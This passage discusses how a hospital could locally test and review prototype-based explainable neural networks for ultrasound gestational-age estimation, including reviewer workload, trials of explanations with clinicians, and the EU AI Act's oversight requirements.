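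The hospital would first need to test where prototypes match in its own images. It could measure part retention, as described earlier, on a sample that radiologists have marked.

Experts would also have to review many of each prototype's matches, not just its training patch, because a shortcut prototype's patch can look like ordinary anatomy. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 20 matches per prototype, the 65 prototypes in the gestational-age network would take about seven hours, but a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes would take over 220. To limit confirmation bias, the reviewer could name the structure in the box before seeing the prototype or the predicted class. Two reviewers would be better than one because experts don't all look for the same things. For example, the clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study used a wide variety of image features to judge age.

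The hospital would need to decide in advance when to withhold explanations, for example whenever misplacement in the local test exceeds a limit. In the gestational-age study, the average error fell by 9.2 days, and the network's estimates accounted for 7.8 of those days, so withholding the explanations would have reduced the average improvement by only about 1.4 days.

A small trial with the hospital's own staff would show whether explanations help them. It should include wrong predictions and misplaced matches, because explanations may do harm when the network is wrong even if they help when it is right. Nothing known beforehand predicted who would benefit, so offering explanations only to junior or senior staff would be guesswork. Nicolson and colleagues suggest looking for formats and training that produce more uniform responses before tailoring explanations to individuals.

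If the scanner or image processing changed, the hospital would have to repeat the local test and the prototype review on new images. Staff who have seen hundreds of sensible matches may check new ones less carefully, although the studies described here were too short to measure this.

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Nicolson and colleagues object that this assumes explanations improve oversight, when explanations made some clinicians less accurate. They argue that regulators may need to assess both the algorithm's performance and how explanations affect different users. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus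 on AI Enters Into Force".
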